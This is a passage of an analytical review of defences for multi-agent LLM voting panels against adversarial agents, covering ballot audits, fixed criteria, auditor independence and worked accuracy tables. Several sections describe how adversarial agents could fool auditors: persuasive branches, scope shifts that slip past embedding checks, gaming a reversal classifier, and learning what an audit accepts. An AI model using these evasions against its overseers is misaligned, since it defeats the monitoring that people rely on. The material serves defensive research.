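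A word-for-word check would catch the heat pump claim, because software could search the article for "30%" and find nothing. But it would also wrongly reject an article that says "just under a third" and wrongly accept one that gives 30% for something else. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses.

Requiring every ballot to quote evidence would favour "pass". An agent that correctly votes "fail" because a figure is missing has no sentence to quote, so the audit would exclude its vote. The operator can avoid this by treating a claim as unsupported unless someone produces a passage that supports it.

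### Auditing the point where agents diverge

An auditor that reads seven complete arguments has to find the important disagreement among many minor differences. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* presents AgentAuditor, a system that finds the disagreement first. Software splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, so the arguments form a tree. Where the tree branches, an auditor model sees the steps the agents share and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. The system follows that branch to the next disagreement and eventually to an answer.

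In the heat pump case, the agents might all note that the report claims a 30% saving and cites an article. One branch would then continue with "the figure isn't in the article", and the other with "the article covers similar pumps, which is enough". The auditor would only have to decide which of these steps follows from the criterion.

The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly on two mathematics sets, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and AMC (competition problems). "Minority right" means the majority was wrong but at least one agent had the correct answer.

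| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Model judge | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

On GSM8K, AgentAuditor chose a wrong answer in 2.7% of the cases where the majority was correct, and the right answer in 65.4% of the cases where only a minority was correct. It therefore improves on a majority vote if there is more than one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. To improve on the vote, the model judge would need about three correct minorities for every two correct majorities, which is unlikely on a panel of competent agents.

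AgentAuditor gained about three percentage points on average across four ways of organising the agents and four sets of questions. All the agents ran on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the gain was smaller with better models. On GSM8K, it was 3.3–4.1 points with a 3B Llama model but only 0.4–0.7 with a 7B Qwen model, which left few mistakes to correct.

An auditor may also favour the more popular branch, even when its evidence is weaker. To counter this, the developers trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches with varying numbers of supporters, so that popularity didn't indicate which branch was right. The method can't help if no agent has the right answer.

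These majorities were wrong because the agents made the same mistakes, and nobody had planted an adversary. An adversary could write a branch to persuade the auditor, or try to avoid creating a branch at all. AgentAuditor uses embeddings to decide which steps to merge, and in the tests by Xu and Ounis, scope shifts often stayed close to the honest ballots. AgentAuditor might therefore merge "some pumps save 30%" with "all pumps save 30%", and the disagreement would never reach the auditor.

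### Deciding when to overturn a majority

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the majority's answer unless the discussion gives strong grounds to doubt it. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions, discussed them for two rounds and voted. They split two to one on 686 questions, and the model in the minority was right on 175 of those, about a quarter.

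A classifier made of decision trees then used 22 features of each discussion to estimate whether the minority was right. Ten features describe how the agents argued, for example whether the minority kept its position or introduced new points. Four describe the pattern of votes. The other eight are GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning, made without access to the right answer.

The classifier reversed 39 majority votes correctly and 9 wrongly, a net gain of 30 questions, or 1.7 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the discussions and made the decisions instead, it reversed 70 correctly and 94 wrongly, which was worse than leaving every majority vote in place.

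The judge may have failed because it intervened too readily. This explanation is simpler than the one from He and colleagues, who blame blind spots that the judge shares with the agents. The minority was right in 43% of the cases that GPT-4o overturned, compared with 26% of all split votes, so it had some ability to recognise a correct minority. The classifier acted only when its estimate exceeded a cut-off, which He and colleagues tuned on each dataset using the correct answers. The judge had no such cut-off and might have done much better with one.

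The tuning also makes the classifier look better than it would on new questions, because He and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same predictions they used to report the gain. One dataset had only 33 split votes. Using a single cut-off for all the datasets, still chosen after seeing the results, reduces the net gain from 30 questions to about 19. Leaving out GPT-4o's ratings reduces it less, to 25, with 32 right reversals and 7 wrong ones.

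A classifier like this could give an adversary a new way to win. The features it used most measured how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, so an adversary could hold its position, keep adding arguments that look new and try to collect endorsements. In six of the nine wrong reversals, a mistaken agent had behaved like a correct minority without any known intention to deceive. An adversary on a panel of three needs a second vote to win a simple majority, but it needs only its own if it can fool the classifier. On the panel of seven, fooling a classifier that can overturn the vote could lower the number of adversaries needed from four to one.

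### Checking why agents changed their votes

Some of the classifier's features concern whether an agent changed its vote because of new evidence or just because others disagreed. He and colleagues required agents to say whether they had changed their position and why, and GPT-4o counted those that had switched without a substantive reason. This count was the classifier's fourth most frequently used feature, so it probably helps to identify unreliable majorities, although frequent use doesn't show how well it would work alone.

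A panel could turn this into an audit. Chang and Chang propose that a system should make no lasting change without a record of the claim, the evidence and the verdict. A panel could apply this to votes by counting a change only if the record includes something new that justifies it. Suppose three of the seven agents switch from "fail" to "pass" on another report. One has found a table in a cited source from which a reader can calculate the disputed figure. The other two say only that the discussion convinced them. The panel would count the first agent's new vote and the other two agents' original votes. The share of justified changes, here one in three, would measure how much of the new agreement is based on evidence.

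A rule like this would have to accept good arguments as well as new documents, since an agent should change its vote if someone points out a mistake in its arithmetic. An adversary could satisfy a loosely written version by introducing a new but irrelevant source before each vote. Agents may also give an acceptable reason for a change they actually made under pressure.

Chang and Chang suggest combining information-theoretic measures with audits of individual claims to check whether agents agree for the right reasons. *TRACE* offers a format and a plan for testing it, but no experimental evidence that the format improves decisions. The idea is promising mainly because it could record why an agent changed its vote, which sealed first votes don't show.

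### Who audits the auditor

An auditor that can exclude ballots or overturn a vote has more power than any single agent on the panel, so it is a more valuable target. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that an auditor's independence is a matter of degree. They grade it from 0 to 3 in three respects:

- Control runs from self-review to an auditor that an outside party appoints and pays, with enforceable access to what it needs.
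- Shared components include the model, its training data, its tools and its safeguards. The fewer the auditor shares with the agents, the higher the grade.
- Evidence runs from an agent's own account to records that protected hardware produces and certifies.

The lowest grade becomes the overall grade. If an outside body runs the audit on certified records but uses the same model as the seven agents, the grades might be 3, 0 and 3, so the overall grade would be 0. That seems harsh, since this audit is still better than one that scores 0 in all three. Reporting the three grades separately, as Ghanem and Al-Bander also do, shows the difference.

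Sharing a model matters because the auditor may miss what the agents missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from reliability engineering. Let γ be the chance that a shared weakness hides a fault from every auditor, and q the chance that an auditor misses it for reasons of its own. The chance that all k auditors miss the fault is

γ + (1 − γ)q^k

Suppose similar auditors all miss the same 10% of faults (γ), and each independently misses 30% of the rest (q). One auditor then misses 37% of faults and three together miss about 12%, but adding more similar auditors can't lower the rate below 10%. Adding an auditor that uses a different model can, at least if it doesn't miss the same faults.

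Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure depends on assumed values, including a 90% common share for an auditor from the same model family, so it isn't an estimate of how real audits perform. The experiments described earlier don't establish that either, because GPT-4o audited explanations by GPT-4o mini in one and judged a panel that included GPT-4o mini in the other. Its poor results may partly reflect weaknesses the two models share.

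Evidence can also be authentic but incomplete. In a register of 3,413 web addresses that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, 82 had to be left out because the software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the reading stopped exactly at the software's size limit. If an agent's copy of an article stops early, the agent may mistakenly report that the 30% figure is missing, and a valid signature on that copy won't reveal the error. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the reading finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

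Some audits take place after the operator has deleted the agents' explanations, for example to protect personal data. A hash of the deleted text can confirm an exact copy, but it can't distinguish a fair paraphrase from a distorted one. Xu and Ounis tried keeping an embedding of the honest explanations instead. With a cut-off that wrongly rejected 5% of fair summaries, the embedding check caught 21% of distorted ones, including 29% of those with substituted reasoning and 10% of those with shifts in scope. An operator who expects a serious audit should therefore keep the explanations if the law allows it.

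### How an audit can silence honest dissent

An audit can meet a 5% target for its false exclusion rate and still remove half of all honest dissent. This happens if one honest ballot in ten disagrees with the majority and every honest ballot that the audit excludes is one of these.

An audit based on word overlap is especially likely to exclude honest dissenters, because an agent that detects something the others missed will probably describe it in different words. On a misleading report, about five of the seven honest agents make the same mistake. If the audit excludes the other two for unusual reasoning, a 5–2 vote for the wrong verdict becomes 5–0, and the operator no longer sees the disagreement that might have prompted a second look.

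Adversaries could exploit the same weakness. If four of the seven agents are adversarial and use the same words, the audit would judge every honest ballot against those words and treat the three honest agents as suspicious. Checks on the evidence itself are safer in this respect because their result doesn't depend on how many agents agree.

An operator can test for this problem by running the audit on old cases in which a lone agent was right, and separately measuring how often it wrongly excludes that agent's ballot. Hiding the vote count from the auditor also helps, as does letting an agent correct a missing citation without changing its vote. The operator should keep the excluded ballots and publish the result both with and without them. If excluding two ballots turns a 4–3 "fail" into a 3–2 "pass", a person should read those two ballots before accepting the verdict.

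## Fixing and auditing together as adversaries increase

No published experiment seems to have compared fixing the criterion, auditing the ballots, doing both, and doing neither on the same panel while adding adversaries one at a time. A few studies test part of this, but a calculated example shows more clearly how fixing and auditing interact.

### A worked example

The figures below are calculated from simple assumptions and don't describe a real panel. Seven agents vote "pass" or "fail", and a coin flip settles ties. Honest agents are right 80% of the time, independently of each other, and the k adversaries always vote wrong. If the criterion isn't fixed, each adversary persuades a further 10% of the honest agents to adopt a reading that makes them vote wrong. The audit removes all the adversaries' ballots and no others, but it happens after the discussion, so it can't undo the persuasion.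 The table shows the percentage of reports the panel judges correctly.

| Adversaries (k) | Neither remedy | Fixing only | Auditing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| 1 | 78.0 | 90.1 | 86.2 | 94.2 |
| 2 | 40.9 | 73.7 | 74.9 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 41.0 | 59.0 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 47.0 | 89.6 |

Take the 59.0% for auditing alone with three adversaries. Between them they convert 30% of the honest agents, so an honest agent votes correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. After the audit, four honest ballots remain:

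- All four are right with probability 0.56⁴ = 0.098.
- Exactly three are right with probability 4 × 0.56³ × 0.44 = 0.309.
- Exactly two are right with probability 6 × 0.56² × 0.44² = 0.364, and the coin then gives the correct verdict half the time, which adds 0.182.

The total is about 0.59. Without the audit, the three adversaries also vote, so the panel succeeds only when all four honest agents are right, which happens 9.8% of the time.

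With one adversary, fixing helps more than auditing, because a single false ballot lowers the panel's accuracy less than weaker votes from all six honest agents. With two adversaries, fixing and auditing help about equally, and their effects partly overlap. Fixing adds 33 percentage points, auditing adds 34, and using both adds 53. With four adversaries, fixing adds nothing by itself but almost doubles the accuracy of a panel that also audits, because better honest judgment matters only when the honest ballots can win.

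The audit in this example leaves the converted agents' ballots in the count. If the auditor could also recognise that these agents' reasons follow the wrong reading of the criterion, and exclude their ballots, auditing alone would give 86.0% with three adversaries, close to the 89.6% for both remedies. But the auditor would need a settled reading to compare the reasons with, and fixing the criterion provides one.

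### Moving the breaking point

Fixing the criteria protects honest judgment, but four adversarial votes out of seven can still decide the result. To change that threshold, the operator has to exclude adversarial ballots or give them less weight.

The weights can come from past performance. In the experiments by Stan and Napoletano, the estimated reliability of an adversarial agent was about 0.18 to 0.24, compared with 0.55 to 0.66 for honest agents. With two options, the adversary's reliability is low enough for its vote to count against the answer it names.

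Excluding ballots also requires a rule that lets the remaining ones decide. An audit that only adds a condition to the vote can block a wrong verdict, but it can't let an honest minority win. In Xu and Ounis's protocol, the quorum doesn't fall when fewer ballots qualify. A panel of seven would still need five signatures, so three honest agents could never reach a verdict by themselves. Xu and Ounis prove that, for the same guarantee, requiring consistent reasons as well as matching votes can't produce a verdict where a certified majority would not. In their tests, the two rules returned verdicts on the same tasks.

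### When the audit makes mistakes

Real audits miss some adversarial ballots and exclude some honest ones. The next table assumes that the criterion is fixed and that the audit excludes 5% of honest ballots, regardless of the vote. Each column shows results for a different detection rate.

| Adversaries (k) | No audit | Detects 10% | Detects 30% | Detects 50% | Detects 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
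| 0 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| 2 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 78.0 | 82.6 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 56.6 | 68.0 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 9.0 | 27.8 | 46.4 | 72.5 |

The range from 10% to 80% covers most of the rates that Xu and Ounis measured at the same 5% false exclusion rate, but they did not measure those rates against adversaries that vote for the wrong verdict.

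With three adversaries, an audit that detects 30% of them raises accuracy from 41.0% to 56.6%, much less than the 89.6% that a perfect audit would give. With one adversary, it makes no difference because the loss of honest votes cancels out the benefit. With no adversaries, it slightly lowers accuracy. An operator who rarely expects more than one adversary would therefore gain little from paying for such an audit.

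Weak detection also changes which remedy works better. With three adversaries, a perfect audit alone beats fixing alone by 18 points. With 30% detection and 5% false exclusion, auditing alone gives 23.0%, compared with 41.0% for fixing alone.

These figures assume that the audit catches or misses each ballot independently. If the three adversaries write alike, so that the audit catches either all of them or none, accuracy with both remedies falls from 56.6% to 53.3%. The analysis in *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for decentralised auditing of AI systems, also assumes independent errors, as well as adversaries that vote wrong at a fixed rate. The paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests using auditors from different model families, assigning them at random and sealing their votes. Sealing votes doesn't stop an adversary from learning over many cases what the audit accepts.

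An adversary that has learned this can reuse the method every time. Suppose the criterion is fixed and the audit catches every adversarial ballot except those written this way. With three adversaries on the panel, accuracy falls from 89.6% to 81.9% if one of their ballots passes the audit and to 61.4% if two do. The adversaries can dictate the verdict once their accepted ballots outnumber the remaining honest ones. The audit therefore lets the panel tolerate more adversaries only to the extent that it still catches those that know about it.

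### When fixing fails or honest agents share errors

A fixed criterion may not prevent all persuasion. If each adversary still converts 5% of the honest agents, half as many as before, three adversaries reduce the accuracy of a perfectly audited panel from 89.6% to 75.8%. With the 30% audit, accuracy falls from 56.6% to 37.7%.

Fixing a bad rubric in place causes a worse failure, and *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) warns that validation may not reveal the problem beforehand. Suppose a report should fail, but the rubric calls for a pass, and honest agents apply the rubric correctly 80% of the time. Even if the audit removed all three adversaries, the four honest agents would return the right verdict only 10.4% of the time. An auditor using the same rubric would find nothing wrong with their reasons.

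Shared errors also limit the panel's accuracy. In the earlier mix of reports, 20% are misleading, and honest agents judge those correctly only 30% of the time. With a perfect audit and a fully fixed criterion, the panel is right on 82.4% of reports with no adversaries and 83.0% with one to four. Adversaries then have almost no effect on accuracy, but the panel still gets about a sixth of reports wrong. Removing a few voters slightly improves accuracy on the misleading reports, because a smaller panel is less likely to follow the common mistake.

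*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looks at 83 items that a decision model called Jev had confidently got wrong. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. None of the median juries clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of items. Some of the reference answers may be wrong where every judge disagrees with them, and the 83 items were not a random sample. Still, an audit that looked for unusual ballots would have found almost nothing on these items.

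### Experiments that test one remedy

In the closest test of fixing, *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), a single agent acted as the programme chair of a conference and decided on papers after reading their reviews. The researchers arranged the reviews so that a majority opposed the conference's real decision. They compared an ordinary prompt with one that stated the chair's obligation. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which the chair followed the adversarial majority, on 30 papers with four models.

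| Adversarial reviews against honest ones | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with obligation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 28 | 24 |
| 3 to 1 | 53 | 27 |
| 4 to 1 | 62 | 37 |

In a test of eight models on 118 papers, the obligation lowered the rate from 48% to 28% when the adversarial majority was three to one. Models that saw only the paper disagreed with the real decision about a third of the time, so the obligation seems to have removed the majority's entire effect in that test.

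The obligation helped less against detailed arguments. When two specific reviews opposed the real decision and two generic ones supported it, the chair sided with the specific ones 51% of the time under the ordinary prompt and 48% with the obligation. Removing all numerical scores from the reviews hardly changed how often the chair followed an adversarial majority, which suggests that the text mattered more than the scores. A clear duty might therefore protect an agent better against an adversarial majority than against a well-written argument for a different standard. But a duty differs from a fixed criterion, and no panel voted in this experiment.

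The nearest test of auditing comes from medicine. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) had two, four or six adversarial assistants recommend the same wrong drug to a model acting as a doctor. A doctor programmed to accept any recommendation backed by more than three assistants resisted two but followed four or six, as its rule required. A doctor told to respect the majority behaved the same way. When a verifier checked the final prescription against medical guidelines, no attack succeeded.

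Each combination in that comparison used only one question. On 50 questions with four adversaries, attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time without the verifier and never with it. However, the verifier's guidelines contained the correct prescriptions, and it replaced any prescription that differed from them, so a panel with this verifier would hardly need to vote. The doctor that was told to reason independently also failed on 98% of questions, but even a small error in the dose counted as a successful attack, so the adversaries may not have caused all of those failures. The verifier checked the verdict, not the ballots, so the experiment can't show what happens when an audit excludes some voters.

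The timing of an audit may matter as much as its accuracy. In the worked example, the audit comes after the discussion. If it stopped adversarial messages before anyone read them, auditing alone would match the results for both remedies. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested a defence that works during the discussion by checking claims against outside evidence, giving unreliable agents less influence and isolating some of them. Over five rounds among six agents, it lowered the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2% and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7%. The average number of further agents that picked up a false claim fell from 1.08 to 0.81, so false claims tended to die out. These figures are for the whole defence and don't show what happens as adversaries are added.

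### One to three adversaries in a fairness audit

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) does vary the number of adversaries, though its auditors exchange statistics instead of reasons. Several auditors check whether a language model treats two demographic groups alike. Each auditor queries the model with its own private examples and sends the others four counts: how many examples came from each group, and how many of those received a positive label. The auditors add up the counts and compare the two groups' rates of positive labels. If the rates differ by no more than 0.05, the model counts as fair.

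An adversary working for the model's provider can invent the counts it reports. The other auditors never see its examples, so they can check only that the counts have a valid form. Biswas and colleagues tested this with 20 honest auditors and a model that labelled 43.6% of comments about Muslims as toxic, compared with 20.8% of comments about Christians. One adversary brought the estimated difference within the fair range after about 80% of the rounds, two after about 25%, and three after about 10%. Three adversaries made up 13% of the auditors, far below the half they would need to win a simple majority vote. Adding up counts resembles taking a mean, which a minority can shift a long way.

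The proposed defence compares each auditor's new counts with its own earlier ones. The new counts get a weight of 1/(1 + S)², where S is how many standard deviations they differ from the old ones, capped at 8. A difference of one standard deviation cuts the weight to a quarter, and a difference of eight or more cuts it to about 1%. The adversaries in this study kept adjusting their counts to cancel out the honest ones, so the defence could detect them.

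On a second dataset, with 1 to 19 adversaries, unfair models passed as fair in 97% of runs without a defence, 24% with a median and 3% with the weights. The median did badly because honest auditors had very different examples, much as honest agents give very different reasons. Even with 19 adversaries among 39 auditors, the two clearly unfair models never passed when the weights were used, but the nearly fair one passed in 20% of those runs.

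Discounting therefore raised the breaking point from one or two adversaries to almost half of the auditors. It probably can't raise it beyond half, because the final verdict is the median of all the auditors' estimates, including the adversaries'. The weights also measure consistency rather than truth, so an adversary that invented the same proportions in every round would get more weight than an honest auditor, whose samples vary by chance. Biswas and colleagues point out that such an adversary couldn't react to the honest counts, but all the adversaries they tested did react, so it is unclear how much harm one that didn't could do.

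### Adversaries that stop trying

A preliminary test with simulated citizens covered a wider range of adversary shares, from 0% to 90%. Ten language-model agents decided together how to invest shared resources over 30 rounds, either by direct vote, through elected representatives or by delegating their votes. The adversaries had instructions to reduce the group's resources while appearing reasonable. The group's decisions broke down only when the share of adversaries was very high.

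This doesn't show that voting is robust, because the adversaries tended to drift back towards cooperation despite their instructions. Adversaries that attack inconsistently can make a panel look much safer than it is. In the worked example with a fixed criterion and no audit, four adversaries that voted wrong only half the time would leave the panel right on about 77% of reports, compared with zero if they always voted wrong. Testers have to check that the adversaries keep attacking before drawing any conclusion from their number.

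### What a decisive experiment would vary and measure

A decisive experiment would give the same reports to a panel of seven under all four arrangements, with zero to four adversaries in each. People outside the panel would decide the correct verdicts beforehand. Some reports should pass under one plausible reading of the criterion and fail under another, because a changed reading affects the verdict only on those. The researchers should also compare panels built from a single model with panels built from several, since members of the two kinds share errors to different degrees.

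In some runs, the adversaries should know how the audit works and be able to practise against it. In others, the audit should take place before the agents read each other's messages. It would also be useful to have a control that excludes the same number of ballots as the audit does, but at random, because an improvement from having a smaller panel could otherwise look like a benefit of the audit.

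Accuracy alone wouldn't explain the result. Each agent should cast a sealed ballot before and after the discussion, so that the researchers can count how many honest agents the adversaries persuaded. They should also record the detection rate, the false exclusion rate and how often the panel returns no verdict. They should split the false exclusion rate by whether the excluded agent was right, because excluding an honest agent that has adopted the wrong reading may help the panel, while excluding an honest dissenter who is right will usually hurt it.

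*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) studies an AI agent that looks for security flaws, with a checking stage that filters its findings. The researchers published their plan in advance, and one part of the study varied two features in all four combinations, over 40 runs. To limit the harm the checks could do, they also required the full design to keep at least 90% of true findings. It kept 93.8%, but the data couldn't rule out a rate as low as 87.5%, so the design failed the test. Findings counted as true if another model had accepted them, because human checks were still unfinished. A panel experiment could set a similar minimum for the share of correct honest ballots that an audit must keep.

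The number of reports needed would depend on the number of adversaries. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. With three adversaries, they would need about 160 reports in each arrangement to distinguish fixing alone (41.0%) from fixing plus the 30% audit (56.6%). With one adversary, they would need about 670 in each to detect the benefit of even a perfect audit (90.1% against 94.2%). Using the same reports in every arrangement should reduce both numbers.
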